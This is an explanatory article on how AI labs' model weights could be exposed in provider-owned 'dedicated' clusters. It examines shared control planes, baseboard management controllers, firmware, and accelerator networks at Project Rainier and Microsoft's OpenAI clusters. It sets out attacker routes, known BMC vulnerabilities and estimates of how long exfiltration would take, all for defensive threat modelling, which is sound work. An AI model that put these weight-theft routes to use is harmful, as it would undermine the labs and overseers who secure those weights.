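# What stays shared when an AI lab rents a dedicated supercomputer: control planes, identity systems and firmware

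## What does a lab get when it rents a dedicated cluster, and what stays shared?

Anthropic and OpenAI are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models, and both do much of their work on computers that other companies own. A cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure builds a cluster of many thousands of specialised chips and rents it to the lab. Such a cluster is usually called "dedicated", and the lab may well have the chips to itself. But in a large cloud, the systems that start the machines, set them up, check who is asking to use them, update their built-in software and get them repaired normally serve other customers too. An intruder in one of these shared systems might reach the lab's models without ever attacking the lab.

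### The weights and the machines that hold them

A trained model is a very long list of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and without the limits the lab puts on its use. The weights take up little space by data-centre standards. Two trillion weights at two bytes each come to four terabytes, which fits on one large solid-state drive. During training, the servers also regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights together with the training state, the running totals needed to resume training. A checkpoint can be several times the size of the weights alone. Labs save checkpoints because parts fail all the time in a large cluster, and without a recent one, a failure would mean losing weeks of work.

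The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips that do neural network calculations far faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. A server is a single computer that holds several accelerators along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Most of these parts contain firmware, software stored in the component itself that runs before or beneath the operating system. A lab that installs its own operating system on a rented server therefore leaves this firmware in place.

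Cloud engineers divide the rest into a data plane and a control plane. The data plane runs the customer's programs, moves data and serves stored files. The control plane creates, configures and stops the resources that do this work. For example, a server uses the data plane to read a batch of training text from storage, while the lab uses the control plane to order 500 more servers or change who may read the storage. Weights have to pass through the data plane and don't need to enter the control plane, but the control plane can still expose them by giving another account permission to read the storage where they are kept.

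A separate management network runs beneath both, and the provider uses it to monitor, restart and update servers and switches. In each server, this network connects to a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's board that can power the machine up or reinstall it even when the main processor is off.

### Project Rainier

Amazon brought Project Rainier, its cluster for Anthropic, into full operation in late 2025 with nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Sixteen chips sit in a server. Four servers, joined by short high-speed links that Amazon calls NeuronLinks, make an UltraServer of 64 chips, and a second network connects the UltraServers within and between data centres. (Amazon writes of "tens of thousands" of UltraServers. Half a million chips make fewer than 8,000 of them, so the phrase fits the number of individual servers, about 31,000, rather better.)

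The cluster has several sites. Amazon names St. Joseph County in Indiana as one, and Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, added Pennsylvania and Mississippi, citing a single unnamed source. He also reported that most of the chips did inference (running finished models for users), and that Anthropic switched some of them to training in the evening, pausing those runs when daytime demand returned. This split matters less for the safety of the weights than one might expect, because a model needs its complete weights in memory both to answer users and to train.

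By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. It had also signed for up to 5 gigawatts of further capacity, with nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and the newer Trainium3 due by the end of the year. In October, Chen and Patel (2026) confirmed in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Anthropic was using both generations in production, for inference and for the practice attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning.

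The best outside figures for the main Indiana campus come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the campus has 18 working buildings and about 1,037 megawatts in October 2026, with 14 more buildings to follow by early 2028. It counts the last two of the 18 as working based only on a rule of thumb for how long buildings take to come into use after they are roofed. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the campus first among the sites the group tracks, but cautions that only about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

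### Microsoft's systems for OpenAI

In October 2025 Microsoft announced a cluster of more than 4,600 Nvidia GB300 GPUs for OpenAI. Buck gave the exact number as 4,608 in *Microsoft Azure Unveils World’s First NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Supercomputing Cluster for OpenAI*, written for Nvidia, and said the cluster was for OpenAI's most demanding inference. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors and 37 terabytes of fast memory, so the cluster has 64 racks. One rack's memory could hold nine copies of the four-terabyte model from the example above, so an intruder who gained full control of a single rack might steal a whole model.

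That cluster is small next to Fairwater, Microsoft's newer family of AI data centres. The site near Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Microsoft (2026) declared its first facility at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, fully operational in June, with a second due in 2028. Epoch AI's July estimates are 369 megawatts for the Wisconsin site (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*) and 636 megawatts for the Atlanta site (*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*). According to the Atlanta entry, a developer called QTS built that site and Microsoft is its tenant. If OpenAI trains there, as Epoch AI thinks likely, it is renting from Microsoft at a site that Microsoft rents from QTS.

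Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the linked Fairwater sites as supporting OpenAI, Microsoft's own AI Superintelligence Team, its Copilot assistants and other workloads. A private fibre network joins the sites so that one training job can run across several of them. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the same network lets the company allocate different workloads dynamically across the combined system, which is closely integrated with "the broader Azure platform". So some software must have the authority to decide whose jobs run on which part of Fairwater, including OpenAI's.

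Neither partnership is exclusive any more. In August, Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that OpenAI was leasing a whole campus outside Azure. In October, Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements. Amazon now sells access to both OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude on Bedrock, its service for running other companies' models. A fault in a system shared across AWS could therefore affect OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time.

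### Three meanings of "dedicated"

"Dedicated" can mean that the provider has reserved the chips so that no other customer's programs run on them, that the whole building is for one customer, or that the cluster has its own control plane, identity system and keys. A lab could have any one of these without the others, and the companies' announcements are a poor guide to which it has. Microsoft uses "dedicated" for the fibre between its sites, and Amazon uses it for the cables inside an UltraServer and for computing power given over to training, but in these cases neither company is describing a customer's exclusive right to anything.

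| Build | Reserved chips | Reserved building | Separate control plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier (Anthropic) | Anthropic has secured capacity; Amazon names no other user but does not promise exclusivity | No statement from Amazon; Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the only user at New Carlisle | No statement |
| Azure GB300 cluster (OpenAI) | Purpose-built for OpenAI, according to Nvidia | No statement | No statement |
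| Fairwater sites (OpenAI and others) | No statement of OpenAI's share | No: Microsoft lists several users | No statement |

The evidence that Rainier's chips are Anthropic's alone is fairly good, though indirect. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, said the lab might use all of New Carlisle's processing power for a single system, according to *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*. However, Amazon writes about keeping the capacity available to "customers", though the plural may just be a stock phrase, and Epoch AI cautions that operators can divide a site between users. The clearest claim to a reserved building concerns a different provider, Fluidstack. Anthropic (2025) described the data centres it is building with that company in Texas and New York as "custom built for Anthropic".

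The last column of the table matters most for the weights, and it is empty. The limited evidence points towards sharing. Amazon calls Rainier an "EC2 UltraCluster", and EC2 is the ordinary service for renting virtual computers from AWS. Nvidia presented OpenAI's GB300 cluster as part of the launch of a new Azure virtual machine series, which is a standard type of Azure product. Both names suggest that requests for these servers go through the provider's usual control plane. But product names are weak evidence. Either company could have built a separate copy for its lab without disclosing it, and providers do run separate partitions for some governments.

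Reserved chips still improve security. Because no other customer's programs run on the lab's servers, no other customer can break out of a neighbouring virtual machine and read the lab's memory. Reserving chips does not stop an attacker who gets in through the software that assigns the servers.

### One training run, from request to checkpoint

Following a single run is the easiest way to see what is shared. Amazon's and Microsoft's announcements do not describe these steps for their labs, so the account below covers how large clouds generally work, and a particular cluster may differ at any step.

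1. An engineer at the lab, or more often a program acting for the lab, signs in to the provider's identity service. The service looks up the lab's identity tenant, its separate directory of users, programs and permissions, and issues a token, a short-lived digital credential that tells other services who is calling and what the caller may do. Nearly every later request depends on a token like this one.

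2. The program sends a request for, say, 1,000 servers to the control plane. The control plane checks the token, confirms that the lab's reservation covers the request, chooses the machines and records them as the lab's. It also sets the rules for which machines may exchange traffic and connects them to storage.

3. Some of the chosen servers may be switched off, or may still carry the remains of an earlier job. The provider's software contacts their BMCs over the management network, powers them up and selects what they start from. Customers normally have no access to this network.

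4. Firmware runs first, on the main board, the network cards and the accelerators. The provider has picked the versions, and the manufacturers have signed them with signing keys, secret keys whose signatures the hardware accepts as proof that the code is genuine. The lab's operating system loads only after this, and it has to rely on whatever the firmware tells it about the machine.

5. A program called a fabric manager sets up the links between the accelerators and decides which of them may communicate.

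6. An orchestrator places the pieces of the job on the servers. It may be the lab's own software, a service of the provider, or a mixture of the two. Microsoft explains why it has to watch so closely: each GPU works on its own slice of the data, shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model together, so one slow part leaves the rest idle. Software that must spot and replace a failing machine within minutes needs broad rights over all of them.

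7. At intervals the servers write a checkpoint to storage, which is often a provider service that thousands of other customers use. The storage service encrypts the files, another service typically holds the key, and the identity system decides who may read them. Until this moment the weights lay spread across the memory of many chips. Now a complete copy sits in one place behind one set of permissions, and this is probably the simplest point at which to steal it.

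8. Something breaks. The orchestrator drops the faulty server, the control plane supplies another, and the provider's technicians test or replace the old one and update its firmware before it goes back into service. If the fault is stubborn, the lab opens a support case, and the provider's staff may ask for logs or for temporary access.

At Rainier, contact between Anthropic and Amazon goes well beyond support cases. Amazon says engineers from Anthropic and from Annapurna Labs, its chip-design arm, communicate almost daily about everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. This close contact is not evidence that anyone at Amazon can read Claude's weights.

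In this sequence, only the accelerators, their host servers and the storage need to hold the weights. The identity service never receives them, and neither does a baseboard management controller (BMC) that is working as intended, but both matter because they have authority over components that do hold the weights.

### Four questions about each shared layer

A shared layer's exposure is the danger it poses to the weights. It depends on how far the layer reaches, how much power it has over the weights, how much of it the lab can see, and how much of it the lab controls.

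Shared layers differ in how many customers one compromise can reach. An intruder in one BMC controls one server. An intruder with the signing key for Trainium firmware might be able to forge updates for every customer on those chips, and Amazon says there are more than 100,000. It is not public whether Rainier runs the same firmware as other Trainium systems. Even a lab that cares only about its own weights should care about reach, because attackers have reason to spend years on a layer that gives them access to thousands of customers, and because an attack meant for somebody else can harm the lab too. However, revenue from a widely used layer also funds a bigger security team, and a hundred thousand customers are more likely than one to notice a flaw, provided it leaves traces they can see.

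An attacker who compromises a shared layer might stop the work, alter the weights or copy them. A stopped run wastes money and time, but the lab can resume from a checkpoint. Altered weights are worse because each later checkpoint may inherit the change, though a lab that notices can go back to a clean copy. If the weights are stolen, the lab can't undo the theft. Which layer poses the greatest risk depends on the kind of harm. Someone in the control plane could shut down a cluster in minutes but find only encrypted files in storage, whereas hostile firmware on an accelerator might read the unencrypted weights while the chip is using them.

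Providers generally give customers a log of the control-plane requests made in their own accounts. They don't usually provide a comparable record of the management network or of each firmware change, so a lab might find no trace of an intruder there. The size of the data offers limited protection against theft. Each GPU in OpenAI's GB300 cluster has an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others, fast enough to move four terabytes in 40 seconds. The connection out of the data centre is likely to be slower. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief would need almost an hour to copy the same amount, and a lab that measures outgoing traffic would have some chance of noticing.

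A lab that rents a dedicated cluster can run its own orchestrator and write its own access rules. It may also be able to hold its own encryption keys or demand attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the software it has loaded. It usually can't refuse a firmware update on a server it doesn't own or inspect the provider's identity service from the inside, so it has to rely on contracts and bargaining for those. A frontier lab has more bargaining power than most customers. Anthropic has committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years, which ought to make AWS willing to consider almost any security demand, but the commitment also makes a threat to leave much less credible.

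## What can the management controller inside each server do?

Some servers in a large cluster fail every day, and sending a technician to each one would be impractical. Operators handle most of these failures remotely, through each server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The severity of a BMC compromise depends on whether an intruder could use the BMC to reach the memory or disks that hold the model weights.

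### A computer that stays on

*Lights Out*, Moore's (2026) slides for the Black Hat security conference, describes the BMC as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash storage and list of accounts, and usually its own copy of Linux. It runs on standby power, so it starts before the rest of the server (the "host") and keeps running after the host shuts down, until the electricity is cut.

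A single BMC login with full rights lets an operator see the host's screen, use its keyboard, control its power and install firmware. The operator can also attach a virtual disk, which is a file that the BMC presents to the host as a USB drive and that the host can start from. All of this works without the host's operating system, which is why BMCs are useful and also why they are dangerous. If a server stops answering, for example, a technician can open the remote console, see that the operating system is stuck, attach a virtual disk with a clean copy and restart the machine.

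Operators send these commands through two main interfaces. The older one, the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), often has its own network socket on the server, sometimes labelled "management", according to Caltech's *IPMI Information*. Its successor, Redfish, works through web requests. Many BMCs offer both.

Researchers published a design flaw in IPMI in 2013. During login, the BMC sends a value derived from the account's password before the caller has authenticated, so a stranger who can reach the BMC can save that value and test password guesses against it offline. The standard requires this behaviour, so manufacturers can't patch it and still comply. Operators have to switch IPMI off or restrict who can reach it. Moore found that 47% of about 130,000 management devices in company inventories still sent out the value.

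Some boards give the BMC its own network port, which the operator can cable to a separate management network. Others let it share the host's network card, and then the only network filter protecting the BMC is one written for the server. On several makes, an IPMI command can switch the BMC between the two, so separate cables don't guarantee separate traffic.

The BMC and the host have internal connections too, and these often have no login at all. On many designs a program with full rights over the host can create itself a BMC account. This is a serious matter for bare-metal rental, where the customer gets the whole physical server and has full rights over the host. Moore notes that bare-metal providers disable the channel. If a provider forgets, a customer could go from a rented server into its BMC and from there onto the management network, where runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*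 warns that an intruder could take over the entire fleet. (runZero is Moore's company.)

### From the controller to the weights

Most of the BMC's functions give an intruder access to the weights only by way of the host. Control of the power switch alone lets an intruder stop a training run but not copy anything. Starting the server from a virtual disk gives access to any unencrypted local disks, but the restart clears the weights from memory and stops the job, which the lab will notice. An intruder would do better to tamper with the start-up process, let the lab's operating system start as usual, and wait for the job to load the weights back into memory from its checkpoint.

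NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* shows that much of this route works. The company's researchers examined BMC firmware made by American Megatrends (AMI), which many server makers use, without access to the source code. They found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits, one of which needed no login. The firmware also lacked protections that ordinary operating systems have had for years, which made the attacks much easier.

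From the BMC, the team then got control of the host's operating system without an account on it. The host's disk was unencrypted, and Secure Boot, which makes a server refuse start-up software that lacks an accepted signature, was off. Enabling Secure Boot might not have helped, because the team confirmed that it could disable it from the BMC by writing to the main board's flash memory. A password on the board's settings would block the easier method of disabling it through the remote console, but probably not the flash memory method. AMI patched the flaws and coordinated fixes with its customers, while NVIDIA issued its own notices so that users of affected NVIDIA systems could act sooner.

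Some BMCs can also read the host's memory directly. On HPE's iLO 4, an older controller, Moore describes a 16-megabyte window that lets the BMC read and write host memory without the operating system detecting it. Researchers used this window in 2019 to recover the NotPetya ransomware's keys from a locked machine. On the ASPEED controller chips in many other servers, an intruder would first have to change protection settings and restart the host. The processor's IOMMU, a unit that restricts which parts of memory each device may touch, can also block the access. Host memory is worth targeting because weights may pass through it when a server loads or saves a checkpoint.

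During training and use, though, the weights mostly sit in the accelerators' memory. On recent NVIDIA boards, a second controller, the HGX Management Controller (HMC), manages the accelerators. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23337* (2025) describes a flaw that let someone with administrator rights on the BMC gain the same rights on the HMC, which could lead to code execution and disclosure of information. It affected GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, and NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) announced a software update that September. OpenAI's Azure cluster uses GB300s, but the affected GB300 version was a "dev drop", which sounds like a development build, so the cluster may never have run it.

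No one seems to have publicly demonstrated reading an accelerator's memory from a BMC or an HMC. Management controllers normally handle temperatures, power and firmware. An intruder who reached the HMC might have to install hostile firmware on the accelerator to get further, and that firmware would need to pass signature checks.

| Power | What an intruder gains | Route to the weights | Main obstacles |
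|---|---|---|---|
| Power control | Stopped servers | None | Recent checkpoints limit the damage |
| Remote console | The host's screen and keyboard | Through the host | Host passwords |
| Virtual disks | A different operating system on the server | Through the host's disks | Disk encryption, Secure Boot |
| Writing main-board firmware | Code beneath the lab's operating system | Through the host, after the job reloads | Firmware signature checks |
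| Host memory access, on some designs | Whatever is in the memory it can reach | Direct, while weights pass through host memory | IOMMU, hardware locks |
| Control of the HMC | Management of the accelerator board | Unknown | Patched firmware, limits inside the accelerator |

Moore split an attack into five steps, from a first connection without a login to control of the host. He concluded that reaching the BMC's firmware was hard and that getting from there to the host was harder. On several of the products he tested, he did not show that an attacker could complete the last step.

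### Amazon's alternative

Amazon's Nitro System instead moves server management to separate cards, which AWS designs itself. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* explains that these Nitro Cards plug into the main board, where customers' programs run, but are otherwise logically isolated from it. A Nitro server may still contain a BMC, with a private connection to the cards.

When a customer rents a whole machine, there is no hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual ones. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Nitro Controller, one of the cards, then runs the main board through the BMC connection and the Nitro Security Chip. The chip checks the start-up software against a hardware root of trust, a component that all later checks assume is correct. AWS also places the chip between the BMC and the main processor, where it can block the fast connection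 that a BMC might otherwise use to read host memory.

Nitro also restricts which components can initiate communication. The hypervisor never initiates contact with the other Nitro components, and they never initiate contact with the control plane outside the server. An unexpected outgoing message is therefore a clear sign of a fault or an intrusion, and AWS says it has built EC2 to contain the problem and raise an alarm. Outgoing messages from a conventional BMC are harder to interpret because it has a full network connection and runs a web server.

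This probably makes an attack from the management side much harder, but it also concentrates trust in the Nitro Controller. Someone who compromised one would have most of the control a BMC intruder has. AWS (2024) describes Nitro as the platform beneath all modern EC2 servers, so a flaw common to the cards could affect a very large number of customers. Project Rainier is an EC2 UltraCluster, so it almost certainly uses Nitro too. The claims about the design's strengths come mostly from AWS itself, though AWS (2026) cites a 2023 architecture review by the security firm NCC Group that supported them. How Nitro manages the Trainium chips is less clear.

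Nvidia's GB300 systems have two kinds of management controller, a BMC and an HMC. Microsoft has its own security hardware for Azure, but it does not explain in its announcements about OpenAI's cluster who can reach those controllers or over what network.

### Cloudborne: second-hand servers

A lab that rents a dedicated server may not be the first customer to use it. Bare-metal providers take each machine back and rent it to someone else, and *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019), by the firmware security company Eclypsium, pointed out that one server could pass through dozens of customers. Eclypsium tested what a previous customer could leave behind.

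Eclypsium rented a server from SoftLayer, IBM's cloud service, altered the BMC's firmware and returned the server. The altered firmware was still there after SoftLayer prepared the machine for its next customer. Eclypsium named this weakness Cloudborne. According to TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers*, the company first chose SoftLayer for convenience and then noticed that the provider used Supermicro hardware already known to be vulnerable. An attacker needed little more than the money to rent such a server.

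IBM said in a notice, reposted in Symmetrical Data Security's *Vulnerability involving IBM Cloud Baseboard Management Controller (BMC) Firmware* (2019), that the problem affected some models at IBM "and other cloud providers". IBM issued new firmware but classed the flaw as low severity, as SC Media's *IBM updates firmware to fix flaw in cloud server's BMC component* reported. It chose that rating partly because a BMC has little processing power or memory. Eclypsium thought the flaw was far more serious because it could expose a customer's data or permanently disable the server. It told Tech Monitor that it still had unauthorised access on 26 February 2019, even though IBM had reportedly reflashed the controllers.

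IBM's argument is reasonable if the concern is a BMC doing heavy computation by itself, but it is weak if an attacker uses the BMC to take over the host, which has ample processing power.

A dedicated cluster should be much less exposed to Cloudborne, as long as the provider installs new servers and keeps them for one lab. Repairs are the likely exception, because a replacement server from the provider's general stock may have been used by another customer. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has said whether this happens in its lab's clusters. For shared clusters, Cyber Security News (2026) recommends checking the BMC firmware again between customers, and cites OpenBMC boot-loader flaws in NVIDIA's DGX B200 as one reason to keep the firmware patched.

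### The first BMC flaw on CISA's list

Cloudborne was a test by researchers, but in June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that real attackers were using a BMC flaw. It added the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). This was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*.

The flaw was in MegaRAC SPx, AMI's BMC software. The BMC accepted requests without a password if they appeared to come from its own server, and an attacker elsewhere on the network could fake this if they could reach the management interface. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* disclosed the flaw in March 2025, and Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum. SecurityWeek lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia among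 the many companies with AMI controllers in their products, though not all of those products had this flaw.

After AMI released its patch, server makers had to add it to their own firmware, and operators then had to install that firmware. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives a deadline of 16 July 2025, three weeks after CISA's listing, to apply the fix or stop using the product if there was none. The deadline applied to US federal agencies, not private cloud providers. The listing proves that attackers exploited the flaw, but CISA's notice did not identify them or their victims, so it does not show that anyone attacked an AI cluster.

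SecurityWeek also reported that the flaw resembled one Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023, and that it was unclear whether the earlier patch had been incomplete. This should concern a lab that relies on assurances that a flaw has been patched.

### AI servers in 2026

In a broader study in 2026, Moore and his colleagues collected 282 firmware versions from 40 manufacturers and used AI models to help analyze them. The models used 38 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) in a month. The team confirmed 123 flaws, nine of them critical. Exploiting most of them required a valid login, but four sequences of flaws could give an attacker administrator rights without one. Attackers can buy the same AI models, and they can exploit the flaws they find without waiting for manufacturers to publish patches.

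Counting the new flaws, an attacker could easily take over 29% of the devices in the company inventories without a login, up from 8%. Those inventories describe ordinary corporate networks, so they are weak evidence of how carefully Amazon or Microsoft runs its own. The flaws in OpenBMC, which is open-source BMC software, are more relevant because large cloud companies use it in their machines, according to Moore. TechSpot reported that the flaws in the login process also affected Nvidia systems derived from OpenBMC.

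runZero advised operators to follow each manufacturer's notices, install patches as they arrived and meanwhile restrict who could reach the controllers. In September, todb (2026), in *Lights Out*, a runZero post with the same title as Moore's talk, disclosed critical login and privilege flaws in OpenBMC's version of IPMI. Cloudflare, which runs servers in hundreds of cities, had chosen OpenBMC because proprietary firmware was less transparent and harder to maintain. That is still a good reason. Outsiders can find flaws in open code more easily, and the operator can fix them without waiting for a supplier.

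OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes a flaw in Ironic, a program that installs operating systems on physical servers. A user with permission to deploy a server could also send commands to its management controller (BMC), which should have been off limits. The flaw affected releases from 22.1.0 onwards, and the developers fixed it in versions 29.0.6, 32.0.2, 35.0.2 and 37.0.1. There is no public sign that Rainier or OpenAI's Azure cluster uses Ironic, but any provider's equivalent has to enforce the same limit.

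Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* described a flaw, CVE-2025-12006, in the BMC firmware of some boards. An attacker who already had administrator rights could run commands on the controller and perhaps compromise it permanently. Supermicro published corrected firmware for each board. In May 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260507109* listed a low-severity flaw in a microcontroller of NVIDIA's B300 that a remote user could exploit to disrupt service. A patch was available.

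### How long would a theft take?

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 8 trillion bits. A management port commonly runs at 1 gigabit per second, so copying the model through one port would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. An intruder who has spent months getting in can wait that long. If the weights were spread evenly over 16 servers and the intruder controlled all 16 BMCs, each would send a sixteenth of the model, and the copy would take a little over eight minutes, assuming the network behind the ports could keep up.

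Getting the weights to the port is harder. There is no known way to read accelerator memory from a BMC, so the thief would have to copy the weights while they are in host memory. A terabyte would fill the iLO 4's 16-megabyte window about 60,000 times. In the arrangement Moore describes, the window stays in one place, so a program on the host would have to keep moving new data into it. A program that can do that already controls the host and could send the weights out far faster through the server's main network card.

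The thief might still prefer the management port, because the lab can measure traffic on its own network but normally can't on the provider's. The provider could make this less attractive by capping outgoing traffic from each BMC. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same model through one port would take more than nine days. The cap would interfere little with normal management, because virtual disks send large files into servers, but the sensor readings and console screens that come out are small.

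### Exposure when clusters share a management network

Each BMC controls one server, so how far an intruder can get from it depends mostly on the network it is connected to. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) warns that GPU clouds can join thousands of servers through shared management networks. If a provider has 200,000 servers on one such network with no internal barriers, and 31,000 of them are the lab's, an intruder who gets into a BMC on any other customer's server can try to attack all of the lab's controllers.

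If the provider splits the network by cluster, that intruder can't reach the lab's controllers directly. Someone who gets into one of the lab's own BMCs can still try to get into the other 30,999, which is why Moore recommends isolating each BMC's network connection instead of putting many on one shared segment. The provider also has to separate the systems and passwords that administrators use, because an intruder on an administration server that can log in to every cluster can bypass the network split. Shared secrets in firmware create a similar problem. Moore found that Supermicro used a single key to encrypt stored passwords across a whole family of controllers, so anyone who extracted the key from the public firmware could read a password file exported from any of them.

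Splitting the network doesn't change what a compromised BMC can do to its own server. It still has great power over the host, though how much it has over accelerator memory remains uncertain. The lab's best protections at this level are encrypted disks, an IOMMU that blocks the BMC, and start-up checks that the BMC can't turn off.

A management network for one cluster would, however, give the lab a better chance of noticing an intruder. On a shared network, the lab may see only that a server restarted. Even the provider can't rely on a BMC's own report of its health. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE controllers in 2021, faked firmware upgrades while staying in place. Cloudflare instead checks records of logins, restarts and firmware changes. On a network for one cluster, the provider could give the lab such records without revealing anything about other customers. Unexpected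 connections would also be easier to spot, because only a few administration systems should ever contact the BMCs.

The provider keeps control whether or not the lab's cluster has its own management network, but a separate network would make it easier to give the lab some say. For example, the provider could hold back a BMC update for the cluster until the lab has tested it, or require the lab's approval before anyone opens a remote console. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft has announced such an arrangement for its lab or said whether the lab's cluster has a separate management network.

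## Who controls the network that joins the accelerators?

An intruder in a BMC would struggle to reach the accelerators' memory, but the accelerators constantly give each other access to it. Chips that train on different parts of the data share the corrections they compute for the model. Inside a rack, several chips may also each compute part of the same layer and swap partial results many times per training step. Many training systems also split the weights among the chips, and each chip fetches the slices it lacks just before it needs them, so the weights themselves repeatedly cross the network.

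Delays leave chips idle, so engineers speed up this exchange with remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving the operating system. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) notes that RDMA also skips the operating system's security checks. Which machine may reach which memory then depends more on the network cards and on whoever configures the network.

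The software that configures the network sets routes and permissions but does not normally handle the data. An intruder who controls it can easily interrupt a job, but to read the traffic they would also have to redirect it, copy it at a switch, or get their own machine admitted to the lab's part of the network.

### NVLink inside the rack

In each rack of OpenAI's GB300 cluster, switches join the 72 GPUs over NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link, with a total bandwidth of 130 terabytes per second, according to Buck. On this generation of switches, the fabric manager sets up routing on the GPUs and a separate subnet manager fills in the switches' routing tables, as NVIDIA (2019) explains in a guide it has kept updating. In these racks, both programs run on one of the rack's switches, usually the first, according to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*.

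An administrator can divide a rack's GPUs into groups with no NVLink path from one group to another. NVIDIA calls each group an NVLink partition, which is unrelated to the cloud partitions that providers run for some governments. The administrator allocates the groups, and the tenant runs jobs in them (NVIDIA, 2025). In a rented rack, the provider is normally the administrator.

By default all 72 GPUs belong to one group, and a group can't extend to GPUs outside the rack's NVLink network. An intruder who controls the fabric manager could therefore move another customer's GPUs into the lab's group only if that customer has part of the same rack, so reserving whole racks protects the lab. Repairs may be an exception. Until an administrator changes the groups, the software adds new GPUs to the default group as it discovers them, so a replacement tray may join without anyone having approved it.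 Joining is not enough to read memory, though, because software on the servers also controls which jobs share it.

Regrouping GPUs is hard to hide. NVIDIA warns that it disrupts running jobs and advises administrators to pause them first. The GPUs then need a reset before they report their new group correctly.

On smaller servers, with eight GPUs, the fabric manager can instead run on the server itself, so a lab that rents the bare machine could operate its own. If several customers share the server, the operator can run the fabric manager in a privileged virtual machine. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager (AF)* describes this arrangement, in which the customers' virtual machines can see their GPUs but not the switches.

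### InfiniBand between racks

NVLink groups don't isolate a cluster's other networks. OpenAI's GB300 cluster connects each GPU to other racks at 800 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers. A subnet manager discovers the devices on the InfiniBand network, chooses the routes and divides the network into partitions.

The subnet manager can run on a switch or on a server. NVIDIA says the version in its MLNX-OS switch software handles up to 2,048 nodes. It also lacks adaptive routing and SHARP, a feature that lets switches add up numbers passing through them. OpenAI's cluster has 4,608 GPUs and uses both features, so its subnet manager probably runs on separate servers, which the provider usually operates.

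Two kinds of key protect the network. A partition key is a 16-bit number in each packet. The subnet manager gives every port a list of allowed keys, and the port drops packets whose key isn't on the list. Partition keys keep customers apart, but they aren't secret and don't encrypt anything. A management key works more like a password, because a device rejects new settings from anyone who can't supply it. If the operator never sets management keys, or an intruder learns them, another machine may be able to reconfigure the network as if it were the subnet manager.

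An intruder who controls the real subnet manager could add an outside server to the lab's partition, reroute traffic, or cut off any machine. Adding a server would not immediately reveal the weights, but it would let the intruder attack the lab's machines from inside the partition. The protocols would offer little defence, because packets in InfiniBand and its Ethernet relative, RoCE, do not identify the connection that sent them. *NeVerMore* (2022) showed that a receiver may therefore be unable to tell a forged packet from a real one.

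### Ethernet and SONiC at Fairwater

Microsoft chose Ethernet, also at 800 gigabits per second, for the network between racks at Fairwater. The switches run SONiC, an operating system Microsoft developed, which lets it use ordinary hardware from several manufacturers. In a network this large, each switch normally gets its settings from the provider's central configuration systems. An intruder therefore has no single subnet manager to attack, but one who got into the central systems could change the rules on thousands of switches.

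A spy would probably gain more from controlling switch software of this kind than from controlling a fabric manager. Ethernet switches can usually copy traffic to another port, a feature engineers use to diagnose faults. An intruder with full rights over a switch could use it to copy the lab's data, and could also redirect or block that data.

The volume of traffic is an obstacle, since one 800-gigabit link can carry six terabytes a minute. The intruder would need somewhere to send the copy and some way to pick out the weights. Microsoft also uses packet spraying, which spreads the packets of one transfer over many routes. A switch in the middle of the network then carries only scattered pieces of each transfer, so the intruder would do better to copy traffic from the switches directly attached to the lab's servers.

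Other companies use SONiC too, so a serious flaw in it could affect many networks besides Fairwater. Microsoft has not said whether Fairwater has its own configuration systems, which matter just as much.

### Amazon's switchless links

According to *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024), NeuronLink cables in a Trainium2 UltraServer connect each chip directly to up to six neighbours. There is no switch to take over, so an intruder who wanted to read or redirect this traffic would probably have to control a chip, its firmware or the server that hosts it. The drawback of this design is that one failed chip can make all 64 unusable.

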